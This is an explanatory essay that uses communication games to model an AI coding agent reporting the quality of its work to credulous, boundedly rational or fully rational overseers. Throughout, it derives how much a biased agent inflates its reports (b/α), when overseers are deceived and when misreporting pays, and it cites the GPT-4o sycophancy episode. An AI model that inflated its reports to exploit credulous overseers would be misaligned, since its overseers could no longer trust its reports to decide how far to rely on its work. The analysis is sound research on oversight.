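# Credulous and boundedly rational overseers in communication games with AI

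## What does theory predict when an AI reports to a fully rational overseer?

A communication game is a mathematical model in which one party has information that another needs for a decision, and the two want slightly different things. Economists developed these games to study advisers, lobbyists and sellers. They also apply to AI oversight, because an AI system often knows more about its own work than the person responsible for it, who decides largely based on the system's reports. A credulous overseer takes each report at face value. A boundedly rational overseer reasons only a step or two about the system's incentives or lacks the time to check. The benchmark for both is the fully rational overseer, who knows how the AI chooses its reports and corrects for it. This benchmark gives sharp predictions, and without them it is hard to say how much harm credulity does.

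### A coding agent and its overseer

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision, finishes a task. It knows how good the result is from the tests it ran and the shortcuts it took. This quality is a number x between 0 (worthless) and 1 (flawless), with every value equally likely beforehand. The agent sends a report to an overseer, who cannot see x. After reading the report, she chooses how far to rely on the work, a number y between 0 and 1. At 0 she throws the code away, at 1 she merges it unread, and in between she reviews it before use, with less review the higher y is.

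In the field's terms, the agent is the sender, the overseer is the receiver, the report is a message and the degree of reliance is an action. Communication is "cheap talk" when messages are free to send and nobody can verify them, so the sender can send any message whatever the facts. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts cheap talk with costly signals, using the job market as an example. An employer can learn something from a degree because degrees are harder for some people to get than for others, whereas anyone can say that they are a good employee.

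The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its most common version each side loses the square of the distance between the action it gets and the action it wants:

- overseer's payoff: −(y − x)²
- AI's payoff: −(y − x − b)²

The overseer's payoff is highest when its reliance on the AI matches the quality of the AI's work, x. The AI's payoff is highest when reliance exceeds x by a constant b, its bias. With b = 0.1, an AI whose code is worth 0.5 does best when the overseer relies on it to degree 0.6. For both, the ideal level of reliance rises with quality. Both know b, but only the AI knows x.

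A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. For an overseer with squared losses, the best response is to set y equal to the average quality of the work that would have produced the report she has read. An equilibrium is a rule for reporting and a rule for responding, each a best response to the other.

### From exact reports to intervals

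Suppose the agent reports the true value of its code, x, and the overseer believes it. An agent whose code is worth 0.5 can then get exactly the reliance it wants by reporting 0.6, so honest reporting is not its best response to an overseer who believes it. If the overseer learns to subtract 0.1 from every report, the agent does best by adding 0.2. However much the overseer subtracts, the agent gains by adding 0.1 more than that, so no fixed amount of inflation is an equilibrium. Any language precise enough to let the agent present its work as slightly better than it is will fail for the same reason.

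The sender can still communicate, but more vaguely. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium is a partition equilibrium, in which the sender in effect divides the range of x into intervals and reveals only which one contains the true value. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs some incorrect statements in the original existence proof; the theorem stands.) A little algebra gives the intervals.

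Write the cut-offs as t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. An overseer who learns only that x lies between two neighbouring cut-offs relies on the work to the degree given by their midpoint. Now consider an agent whose quality sits exactly on a cut-off, tⱼ. Slightly worse work should lead it to name the lower interval and slightly better work the upper one, so at tⱼ it must be indifferent. Because losses are symmetric, indifference means that its ideal, tⱼ + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

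tⱼ + b = ½ · [ (tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2 + (tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. This lengthening keeps the agent from exaggerating, because claiming the next interval up raises reliance sharply and, if that interval is long, raises it past the point the agent wants.

When b = 0.1, two intervals can fill the range from 0 to 1. The second must be 0.4 longer than the first, so they are [0, 0.3] and [0.3, 1]. The overseer responds to a "low" report with reliance 0.15 and to a "high" report with 0.65. An agent at the cut-off, with quality 0.3, wants reliance 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response. An agent with quality 0.25 wants 0.35 and prefers the low report, while one with quality 0.35 wants 0.45 and prefers the high report. Three intervals do not fit, because even if the first had no length, the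 other two would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1.

Within an interval of length ℓ, the overseer's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and x falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so her expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The AI's expected loss is higher by b², at about 0.041. With no report, the overseer would rely on everything to degree 0.5 and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so a credible one-word report, "high" or "low", reduces it by nearly two thirds.

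A smaller bias allows more precise messages. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) computes the equilibrium for several values of b as a benchmark for testing language models. The rows below for b = 0.10 and b = 0.25 apply the paper's formulas to two values it doesn't cover.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Overseer's expected loss | AI's expected loss | AI's expected loss if the overseer knew x |
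|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0100 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

### Babbling, and which equilibrium to expect

In the last row, one interval covers the whole range, so the report conveys nothing. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. The overseer ignores whatever the agent writes and relies on all work to degree 0.5. The agent then has no reason to make its reports depend on quality, so she is right to ignore them. Once b reaches a quarter of the whole range, babbling is the only equilibrium.

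Babbling, in which the sender's messages carry no information and the overseer ignores them, is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, even at zero. With b = 0.1, the theory therefore allows both babbling and the two-interval language. Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals because both parties prefer it to all the others before the sender learns x. This preference doesn't explain how they would reach it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out that equilibrium analysis doesn't show how players arrive at an equilibrium, or whether they arrive at one at all. They also doubt that naming one's interval is an obviously natural way to use words, and coding agents don't finish a task by reporting that its quality is between 0.3 and 1.

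*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies what a learning algorithm settles on when it is the sender. The sender is a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state and sends the messages with higher estimates more often. The receiver is fully rational, so at every moment she knows the sender's current reporting rule and responds to it optimally. When the two have the same interests, babbling does not last. Once some message happens to go with some state slightly more often than chance, the receiver's response to that message shifts slightly toward that state. The sender then earns more from sending the message in that state, and so sends it there more often. In the baseline with 21 states, any outcome that the learner settles on delivers at least 98 percent of the benefit of full information.

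Calvano and colleagues prove that when the learner is biased, no outcome is stable under this kind of learning, including the Crawford-Sobel partitions. In their simulations, the algorithm sends the same message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, its reports stay close to fully revealing, but the meanings of its messages keep changing because in each state the algorithm gains by sending the message for the state just above. Both sides end up with higher payoffs than in the best equilibrium. The figure of 0.031 for the overseer may therefore be too pessimistic when an AI learns how to report from reward, provided that she keeps up with the changing meanings. This is a demanding condition, and Calvano and colleagues relax it only as far as a receiver who learns faster than the algorithm.

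### Two predictions

After each report, a rational overseer sets her reliance equal to the average quality of the work behind it, so her errors average zero. In the example, after a "high" report she relies too much on work worth less than 0.65 and too little on work worth more. The first prediction is therefore that the AI never deceives her on average, whatever words it uses. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, state the standard result this way before departing from it: the receiver undoes any bias in the message, and the conflict of interest only reduces the amount of information that gets through. The result holds even if she is unsure of the AI's motives. Ottaviani and Squintani note that it survives in a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver cannot tell whether the sender is biased.

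A fully rational overseer can be right on average and still be wrong in a predictable set of cases. On one task in ten, x lies between 0.3 and 0.4. The agent then says "high" and the overseer relies to degree 0.65, although 0.15, her response to a "low" report, would have been closer to the truth. She knows that this happens, but she could avoid it only by ignoring the reports, which would leave her much worse off.

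The second, less intuitive prediction is that the AI's bias hurts the AI itself. Average reliance is 0.5 whether the overseer knows x exactly, learns which of two intervals contains it, or learns nothing (babbling). No reporting strategy changes this average, so the AI never gets the extra 0.1 of reliance it prefers. With two intervals, this shortfall accounts for b² = 0.01 of the AI's expected loss of 0.041. The remaining 0.031 comes from the overseer's imprecise knowledge of x, and the AI bears all of it because it also prefers reliance to track the quality of the work. If the overseer knew x, the AI's expected loss would fall to 0.01.

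An AI in this position would do better if it could commit to exact honesty before starting the task. Cheap talk rules this out because once the agent has seen x, it has an incentive to report slightly more than x, and the overseer knows this. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that assuming no commitment is right for language models that give advice, because they usually speak after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a reporting policy that outsiders could verify.

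Observations could contradict either prediction by showing that reliance exceeds quality on average or that a biased AI gains by inflating its reports. Both predictions depend on the overseer correcting for that inflation, which requires her to know the size of b, the usual spread of quality, and what the AI's words have come to mean. Some overseers believe whatever they read, and people in laboratory games do not follow the theory closely either.

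### Misreport and deception

If an agent writes "1.0" after every task worth more than 0.3, and the overseer knows that "1.0" means "above 0.3", the outcome is again the two-interval equilibrium. Nearly all of these reports are literally false, but they don't mislead the overseer, so they are misreports, not deception. A misreport is a report whose literal meaning differs from what the AI knows or has been told. Deception is a misreport that leaves the overseer with a false belief. An agent that sincerely reports a mistaken belief about its own code neither misreports nor deceives.

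The distinction follows Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*. Sobel calls a message a lie if its accepted meaning is that the state is in a particular set and the state is not in that set, whether or not anyone believes the message. Any partition equilibrium has an honest version, in which the agent names its true interval, and a dishonest version with the same intervals under false labels. The payoffs are identical. Sobel mentions earlier work with Kartik in which further restrictions on how players use ordered messages leave only the version where every agent exaggerates, which makes the overseer no better or worse informed.

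Sobel defines a message as deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver's beliefs nearer the truth. More exactly, the belief after the deceptive message is a mixture of the belief the other message would have produced and a belief that gives the truth no chance. The words "on average" matter in the first prediction because a rational overseer can be right on average and still be deceived in individual cases. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 50 work. It reports "works" for all of those and for 25 of the broken ones, and admits that the other 25 are broken. A rational overseer who reads "works" puts the chance that the patch is sound at two thirds, which is the actual share of sound patches among the 75 with that label. But the agent has deceived her about each of the 25 broken patches among them, because admitting that the patch was broken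 would have told her the truth.

Sobel keeps harm apart from both notions. A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. The "high" reports for work worth between 0.3 and 0.4 are damaging in this sense, but they need not be deceptive, since the agent may have no message that describes its work more accurately in the overseer's eyes. (Sobel's notion of deception is also wider than the one above in one respect, as it covers true statements that leave something out when full disclosure was possible.)

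Sobel's test does not depend on why the sender chose its words. Many people would hesitate to call something deception unless it was intended, and it is unclear what could count as intention in an AI system. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed definitions of belief, intention and deception based only on behaviour, using causal graphs of who observes what and whose payoff depends on what. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates them. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning that it would be content to switch if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if it intentionally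 causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the proposition, and the sender does not believe it.

In their worked example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender gains 2 if it is not attacked and another 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to stand when strong and retreat when weak. The opponent sees only whether the defender stands or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak defender. In equilibrium the defender always stands, and the opponent would attack only after a retreat. A weak defender therefore gets 2 by standing and would get 1 by honestly retreating. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak defender would retreat and get 3, so it stands only to prevent an attack, which is the intention the definition requires. The opponent acts as if the defender is strong, which is wrong one time in ten but is still a best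 response. So here too, a fully rational player can be deceived in individual cases.

The same test applies to the coding agent. The test is whether the agent would still have an incentive to misreport if the overseer's reliance were fixed, so that the report could no longer affect it. If the incentive disappears, influence over her was the reason for the misreport. Establishing this doesn't require finding a wish or a plan inside the system.

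### Where a bias could come from

The predictions above do not require an AI to have beliefs or desires. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, objects that classical game theory assumes every player has them, and that this assumption does not extend to AI. This seems right about psychology, but the sender that Calvano and colleagues study is a table of numbers, and its bias is a term in the formula that scores its messages. The bias b requires only a process that adjusts the system's reports toward higher scores, and scores that are highest when the overseer relies on the work more than is warranted.

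Approval is one source of such scores. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, training had included an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Commercial goals are another source. Hasani Balyani and colleagues list recommender systems that optimise for engagement, sales assistants for purchases and negotiating agents for concessions. A third source is delegation. Hila notes that developers can engineer chatbots to foster dependency in their users. A coding agent may earn its score when an overseer accepts its work, and lose some of it only if somebody later traces a fault back to the agent. If faults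 surface late or never, the agent scores best when the overseer relies on its work more than the work's true quality justifies.

Whether the model applies depends on the deduction. An agent that scored points for acceptance alone would want full reliance on everything, good or bad, and no constant b describes that preference. Like the job applicant's, its reports would tell an overseer nothing if she knew its incentives. But assuming that she knows them is demanding, even if the overseer is the company that set them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the release of the GPT-4o update to April 25 and the start of its withdrawal to April 28. During those three days, a fully rational user would have had to know the size of a bias that the developer, by its own account, had missed.

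## How do reports change when some overseers take them at face value?

Some overseers don't correct for an AI's bias when they read its reports, because they don't know about the bias or never think about it. Let α be the credulous share, the probability that a given report reaches an overseer who believes it literally. With probability 1 − α, it reaches a strategic overseer, the fully rational reader of the standard model. The AI knows α but not which type of overseer will read a given report.

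### Why talk stops being cheap

If a coding agent swapped "high" and "low" in all its reports, a strategic overseer would swap her responses, but a credulous overseer would still take the reports literally. She answers "0.8" with reliance 0.8 whatever rule the agent follows, so the literal content of a report now affects the agent's payoff. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, describe this as a change from cheap talk to "costly talk". A high report can hurt the agent only by leading a credulous overseer to rely on the work more than even the agent wants. Writing "0.9" is riskier for an agent whose work is worth 0.3 than for one whose work is worth 0.8, so a strategic overseer can learn about the work from the report, much as an employer learns about an applicant from a degree.

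An influence diagram can show the same point. It is a graph with a node for each decision, chance event and payoff, and arrows for what depends on what. Ward and co-authors define deception using causal graphs of this kind. A strategic overseer's reliance is a decision node, because she chooses what is best for her given what she expects of the AI. A credulous overseer has the same payoff, but her reliance follows from the report by a fixed rule. Her reliance is therefore better drawn as a chance node whose outcome is certain once the report is known. Ottaviani and Squintani make the equivalent point that, because the naive receiver's action follows the message, the message directly affects the sender's payoff, whatever strategies the other players use. Reporting to a credulous overseer is therefore an ordinary optimisation problem for the AI, rather than a game against a strategic opponent.

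Kartik and colleagues note that the results hold even if no receiver is credulous, as long as the sender believes the receiver could be.

### How far the AI inflates

The simplest result requires an unbounded scale, so we assume for now that x can be any real number, as profit and loss can in principle. Losses are squared distances, as before. No fixed amount of inflation is stable when all overseers are strategic, but having some credulous overseers restrains the escalation.

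Suppose that the AI habitually adds c to the truth and that strategic overseers subtract c. The AI considers adding a further ε. Strategic overseers would then rely to degree x + ε and credulous ones to degree x + c + ε, while the AI's ideal is x + b. Its expected loss is

(1 − α)(ε − b)² + α(c + ε − b)²

The habit is a best response only if this loss is smallest at ε = 0, so its slope there must be zero:

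−2(1 − α)b + 2α(c − b) = 0

The term with the minus sign is the AI's gain, per unit of extra exaggeration, from strategic overseers, who rely b less than it would like. The other term is its loss through credulous overseers, who already rely c − b more than it would like. The two balance when αc = b, which gives

c = b/α, and so a report of x + b/α

Strategic overseers subtract b/α from the report and learn x exactly, while credulous overseers always rely on the work too much, by b/α. The calculation doesn't depend on how common each value of x is. Kartik and colleagues reach the same rule without assuming constant inflation. They allow any smooth reporting rule μ(x) that gives each value of x its own message, and derive the condition (1 − α)b = α(μ(x) − x − b)μ′(x), which μ(x) = x + b/α satisfies.

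Unlike in the standard model, a biased AI reveals everything to anyone who can decode its report and systematically misleads credulous overseers.

The formula also has the credulous share in the denominator, so inflation grows as credulous overseers become rarer. With b = 0.1, the AI adds 0.1 if every overseer is credulous, 0.2 if half are, 1 if one in ten is and 10 if one in a hundred is. If every overseer is credulous, the AI has no reason to go beyond x + b, since that report already gets it exactly the reliance it wants. It exaggerates more when some overseers are strategic because they discount its report, but exaggerating too much would make credulous overseers rely on it more than it wants. When credulous overseers are few, their excess reliance adds little to the AI's expected loss, so each of them has to be very badly misled before the AI stops exaggerating further.

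The escalation is easier to see if the two sides adjust in turns. When strategic overseers subtract d, the AI's best response is to add b + (1 − α)d. With b = 0.1, α = 0.5 and d starting at 0, the AI first adds 0.1. The overseers learn to subtract 0.1, so the AI moves to 0.15, then 0.175, then 0.1875, approaching 0.2. With α = 0.01, inflation rises by almost the same amount in each of the first few rounds (0.1, 0.199, 0.297) and eventually approaches 10. With α = 0 the increases never shrink, which is the failure described earlier for the standard model. An overseer who reasons only a step or two along this sequence subtracts too little, and her error is much larger when few of her colleagues are credulous.

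Discounting every report by a rule of thumb does not help much either. Kartik and colleagues allow for partly naive receivers, who suspect exaggeration and discount reports without working out the equilibrium. If all the non-strategic overseers subtract a fixed amount d, the calculation above gives inflation of b/α + d. The AI adds the discount back, so their reliance is still too high by b/α, as if they had believed every word.

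The same formula applies when an AI sends one report to many overseers and cares only about their average reliance. That average is α(x + b/α) + (1 − α)x = x + b, which is what the AI wants. With a single overseer of unknown type, reliance is higher than the AI wants if the overseer is credulous and lower if the overseer is strategic.

### A scale with a top

Most reports use a bounded scale. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the agent inflates by 0.2, it would have to report work worth 0.9 as 1.1. Ottaviani and Squintani assume that even a credulous overseer knows where the scale ends and treats any report above 1 as 1, so the agent can't inflate by the full 0.2 when quality is near the top. If she believed reports above 1, the agent's reports would still fully reveal quality.

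In one equilibrium, the agent reports x + b/α for values of x up to a cut-off a₀, and strategic overseers learn the truth. When x is above a₀, reports bunch at the top of the scale, and strategic overseers learn only that x is above a₀.

For b = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the cut-off takes a few lines to find. An agent exactly at a₀ must be indifferent between the two kinds of report. If it reports a₀ + 0.2, a credulous overseer relies 0.1 more than it wants and a strategic one 0.1 less, for an expected loss of 0.01. If it reports "1", a credulous overseer relies fully and a strategic one relies to the degree of the midpoint between a₀ and 1. Writing w for the width of the top interval, 1 − a₀, indifference requires

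½(w − 0.1)² + ½(w/2 − 0.1)² = 0.01

which simplifies to 1.25w² = 0.3w, so w = 0.24 and a₀ = 0.76. An agent whose work is worth 0.5 writes "0.7". One whose work is worth 0.76 writes "0.96", and anything better gets a "1", to which a strategic overseer responds with reliance 0.88 and a credulous one by merging the code unread. On 76 percent of tasks the strategic overseer now knows x exactly. In the standard model, with the same bias, she never learned more than which of two intervals contained it.

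Other credulous shares, with b still at 0.1, give the following values in Ottaviani and Squintani's formula.

| Credulous share α | Inflation below the cut-off | Cut-off a₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | would be 1.00 | no such equilibrium |

As credulous overseers become rarer, inflation uses up more of the scale and the revealing part shrinks. At α = 0.1, even worthless work would need a report of "1", and the construction fails. So the claim that a few credulous overseers are enough for full revelation holds only when the scale has no upper limit. On a bounded scale, the extent of revelation depends on the size of b/α relative to the scale's length. Ottaviani and Squintani show that as the scale grows, with b and α fixed, the bunched part becomes a negligible share of it.

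Reports can bunch in one or more top intervals. There is one interval for α above a quarter, two for α between a twelfth and a quarter, and more as α falls further. With two, the agent uses slightly different reports close to 1, say "0.99" and "1". Credulous overseers hardly notice the difference, but strategic ones infer a different interval from each report. Ottaviani and Squintani see a resemblance between this bunching and laboratory games by Cai and Wang, where senders with a large bias chose the highest available message 57 percent of the time.

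The equilibrium, as Ottaviani and Squintani write it, depends on an implausible assumption about very low reports. An agent with worthless work reports "0.2", and no agent ever reports anything lower. But an agent with worthless work would like to report "0.1", because a credulous overseer would then rely on the work exactly as much as the agent wants. The agent would lose nothing with a strategic overseer if she drew the natural conclusion that the work is worthless. To rule this out, Ottaviani and Squintani assume that a strategic overseer who reads a report below 0.2 takes the work to be flawless.

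*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) fixes this problem by starting the reporting rule from what the agent with the worst work would report if the overseer already knew the work's quality. Here that report is 0.1. Inflation then rises from 0.1 towards 0.2 and is within 0.01 of 0.2 once x reaches 0.14, so the cut-off at 0.76 hardly moves. For the unused reports between 0.96 and 1, it is enough to assume that a strategic overseer treats them as coming from work worth 0.76, which is not a strange assumption.

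### Do the ordinary partitions survive?

An equilibrium with inflated, revealing reports is not always the only one. Ottaviani and Squintani prove that every partition outcome of the standard model remains possible when α is small enough. In those outcomes, nobody exploits the credulous overseers.

In the standard model with b = 0.1, the two intervals are [0, 0.3] and [0.3, 1]. The agent writes "0.15" for work in the lower interval and "0.65" for work in the upper one. A strategic overseer would choose these degrees of reliance anyway, and a credulous overseer chooses them by taking the report literally, so both act the same way and are right on average. But the presence of credulous overseers makes the language less arbitrary. With only strategic overseers, the agent could use a dozen different phrases for the upper interval. Now it must keep to one, because credulous overseers would react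 differently to each phrase and the agent would not be indifferent between the phrases.

An agent whose work is worth 0.8 would like reliance of 0.9, so it has a reason to depart from the equilibrium and report "0.75", which credulous overseers would believe. The equilibrium survives only if strategic overseers respond to this unexpected, higher report by lowering their reliance. With α = 0.1, they would have to lower it from 0.65 to about 0.64. Average reliance would then stay at 0.65, and the agent would only add uncertainty about how much its overseer relies on it, which squared losses make unattractive. Similarly, an unexpected "0.55" would have to raise strategic overseers' reliance to about 0.66. Strategic overseers must therefore infer that the work is worth less when a report is unexpectedly high, and more when it is unexpectedly low.

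Ottaviani and Squintani call these beliefs "somewhat implausible". An overseer who sees "0.75" for the first time, from an agent that has only ever written "0.15" or "0.65", may well be puzzled, but it would be odd to conclude that the work is slightly worse than usual. Kartik and colleagues expect that a standard refinement, a rule for discarding equilibria that depend on unreasonable beliefs, would leave only the revealing equilibria on the endless scale, but they argue this by analogy with related work and do not prove it. On present evidence, the partitions seem possible but fragile.

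### Honest agents among the strategic ones

If some agents always tell the truth, beliefs about unexpected reports are no longer arbitrary. An honest agent whose work is worth 0.75 writes "0.75", so strategic overseers sometimes see that report and have to interpret it based on what the work behind it is usually worth, which rules out the peculiar beliefs.

Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, builds a model on this idea. With some probability the sender is honest and reports the true state, and with some independent probability the receiver is naive and believes the report. Otherwise both are strategic. Chen studies equilibria in which the strategic sender never makes a lower claim for a better state. In these equilibria, strategic senders exaggerate, strategic receivers are sceptical, and messages cluster. More surprisingly, a strategic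 receiver may respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, attribute these reversals to the honest senders.

A cruder example than Chen's shows how a higher report can earn less reliance. Agents report the quality of code on a scale from 1 to 10, and every grade is equally likely. Nine in ten agents are honest. The rest are strategic and always report "10", because they want as much reliance as they can get whatever the grade. Out of 100 tasks, ten at each grade, a strategic overseer can expect 19 reports of "10". Nine come from honest agents with flawless work, and ten come from strategic agents whose work averages 5.5, so work reported as a "10" averages about 7.6. Only honest agents report "9", so all work reported as a "9" is grade 9, and a strategic overseer relies more on a "9" than on a "10".

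Strategic agents keep reporting "10" because credulous overseers still take it at face value, even though the others heavily discount it. If six overseers in ten are credulous, the average reliance on a "10" is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7.6, which is slightly more than the 9 that a "9" would get. With fewer credulous overseers, some strategic agents would switch to "9", and the other overseers would then discount that report too.

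Chen also examines what happens when honest senders and credulous receivers both become vanishingly rare. The game is then almost pure cheap talk, and Chen finds that the limit is a most informative equilibrium of the standard game. This gives a reason, which Crawford and Sobel lacked, to expect the partition with the most intervals.

The reason is that the agent with the worst work may want to reveal how bad it is. Chen and colleagues call an equilibrium acceptable if this agent has "no incentive to separate", meaning that it does at least as well as it would if the overseer knew its work was worthless. Suppose b = 0.1. An agent with worthless work wants reliance of 0.1, and if the overseer knew the truth it would get 0, which is 0.1 away. Under babbling it gets 0.5, which is 0.4 away, so it would rather reveal the truth. In the two-interval equilibrium it gets 0.15, which is only 0.05 away,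 so it would not. In ordinary cheap talk, the agent's preference for revealing the truth doesn't rule out babbling, because a babbling overseer ignores all reports. Once some agents are honest, a report of "0" can be credible, and babbling breaks down. Chen and colleagues show that with evenly spread quality and squared losses, only the equilibrium with the most intervals is acceptable.

The argument covers only equilibria in which better work never leads to a lower claim. Chen and colleagues point out that if the numbers of states, messages and actions are all finite, any equilibrium of the original game, including babbling, can be the limit of equilibria that break this rule. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) argues that play converges to the informative outcome if each side keeps adopting its best response to the other, but it also requires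 monotonic strategies. The biased learning algorithm that Calvano and colleagues simulated did not have this requirement, and it never settled on a partition. The selection argument therefore applies to a trained AI system only if the system's claims never fall as the quality of its work rises, which is an empirical question.

In Chen's limit, the AI sends only the top messages. With b = 0.1, strategic overseers still learn whether the work is in [0, 0.3] or [0.3, 1], but from reports that are all close to 1. Any credulous overseer who remains will therefore rely almost fully on all the work, including worthless code. The partition outcome described earlier, with its reports of "0.15" and "0.65", gave strategic overseers the same information without harming credulous ones.

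The limit also differs from the result on the endless scale, where any positive credulous share, however small, allows full revelation. As α falls, b/α grows without limit, which an endless scale can accommodate but a scale from 0 to 1 cannot. On the bounded scale, the agent therefore falls back on a few coarse categories, all expressed in superlatives.

### Lying costs do the same work

An AI might also hold back from exaggerating because auditors may catch and penalise some false reports, or because faking the evidence may take effort. Kartik (2008) shows that such lying costs and credulous overseers have the same mathematical form. Dividing the AI's expected payoff by 1 − α, where α is the credulous share of overseers, gives its payoff from a strategic overseer minus a penalty that depends only on the report and the truth, with weight k = α/(1 − α). A credulous share of one half gives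 a weight of 1, and a share of one tenth gives about 0.11.

The effects of credulous overseers and a penalty for lying are not quite the same. Kartik and colleagues work out a case in which all overseers are strategic and the AI incurs a penalty of k(m − x)² for reporting m when the truth is x, on a scale that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Inflation is zero for the worst work and rises towards b/k as the work improves. With a credulous share α, inflation is b/α, which equals b + b/k when k = α/(1 − α). The extra b arises because, even if the strategic overseers already knew the truth, the AI would still report x + b to get the reliance it wants from the credulous ones, whereas an AI facing only a lying penalty would report x.

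In both cases, a weaker restraint leads to more inflated reports, and a scale with a top prevents full revelation. Kartik proves that no lying cost, however high, makes every report on such a scale fully revealing if the truthful report has the lowest lying cost. Low states send distinct reports, while high states pool at the top of the scale. Reports are close to the truth when lying costs are very high, but very low costs produce large pools and extreme claims.

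When every overseer is strategic and the AI faces a lying cost, reports run above the truth but deceive nobody on average. Credulous overseers, however, are deceived by inflated reports. The inflation can be the same size in both cases. With b = 0.1, either a lying cost of k = 0.5 or a credulous share of α = 0.5 leads to reports about 0.2 above the truth over most of a long scale. Comparing an AI's reports with the facts can therefore measure the inflation precisely, but finding out whether it deceived anyone also requires data on what the overseers did.

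Penalties can also apply to the false belief instead of the false statement. Eilat and Neeman (2023) find that under such penalties, communication need not be monotone. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, combine both penalties in one model, with a scale that is unbounded in both directions. As the lying cost shrinks towards zero, reports become fully revealing and the average exaggeration grows without bound, but when the cost is exactly zero, full revelation is impossible. This matches the b/α pattern, with a small penalty in place of a small credulous share.

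Their model adds an imperfect language, in which the literally correct report is a noisy measure of the truth. For a coding agent, that report might be the share of tests its code passes. A higher lying cost then reduces exaggeration, but it also ties the report more closely to the test results, including their errors, even when the agent knows better. A higher cost of deception instead leads the agent to filter out more of the tests' errors and to exaggerate more. A strategic overseer can subtract the added exaggeration, but a credulous one will not.

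## When does misreporting to credulous overseers pay?

An AI that adds b/α to every report is making its best response to how its overseers interpret reports, yet it can still be worse off than an AI that everyone knows to be honest. Whether misreporting benefits the AI is therefore at least three questions: whether one more exaggeration raises its payoff, whether habitual exaggeration gives it a higher payoff than a binding promise of honesty, and whether it gains when more of its overseers are credulous. The answers differ and depend a good deal on the AI's objective.

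### One lie and a habit of lying

Suppose again that the scale is unbounded and losses are squared. If every overseer believes the AI is honest, the AI loses b² by reporting the true value and nothing by adding b to it. It therefore always gains from a first lie, whatever share of overseers is credulous.

Once strategic overseers expect inflation of b/α and subtract it, the AI gains nothing by exaggerating further, but stopping leaves it worse off. With b = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the AI normally adds 0.2. If it reports the truth once instead, strategic overseers still subtract 0.2, so their reliance falls 0.3 below the AI's preferred level, while credulous overseers' reliance is 0.1 below it. The AI's expected loss is 0.05, compared with 0.01 if it had inflated as usual. It therefore keeps inflating, even if it would have been better off never starting.

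To see when that is the case, add up what the AI loses in equilibrium. Strategic overseers work out x and rely b less than it wants, while credulous ones rely b/α − b more than it wants:

(1 − α)b² + α(b/α − b)² = ((1 − α)/α) · b²

Kartik and colleagues derive this expression and point out that the AI's payoff rises with α. If the AI made a binding promise of honesty and everyone believed it, its loss would be b². The AI loses less by misreporting only if (1 − α)/α is below 1, meaning that more than half of the overseers are credulous. For b = 0.1 the losses are as follows.

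| Credulous share α | Inflation b/α | AI's loss when it inflates | AI's loss under believed honesty | Credulous overseer's loss, b²/α² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0156 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Strategic overseers lose nothing in any row because they recover x exactly. When a quarter of overseers are credulous, the AI loses three times as much by inflating its reports as it would by reporting honestly, and each credulous overseer loses sixteen times as much as she would if all overseers were credulous. The AI keeps inflating only because it cannot commit to honest reporting.

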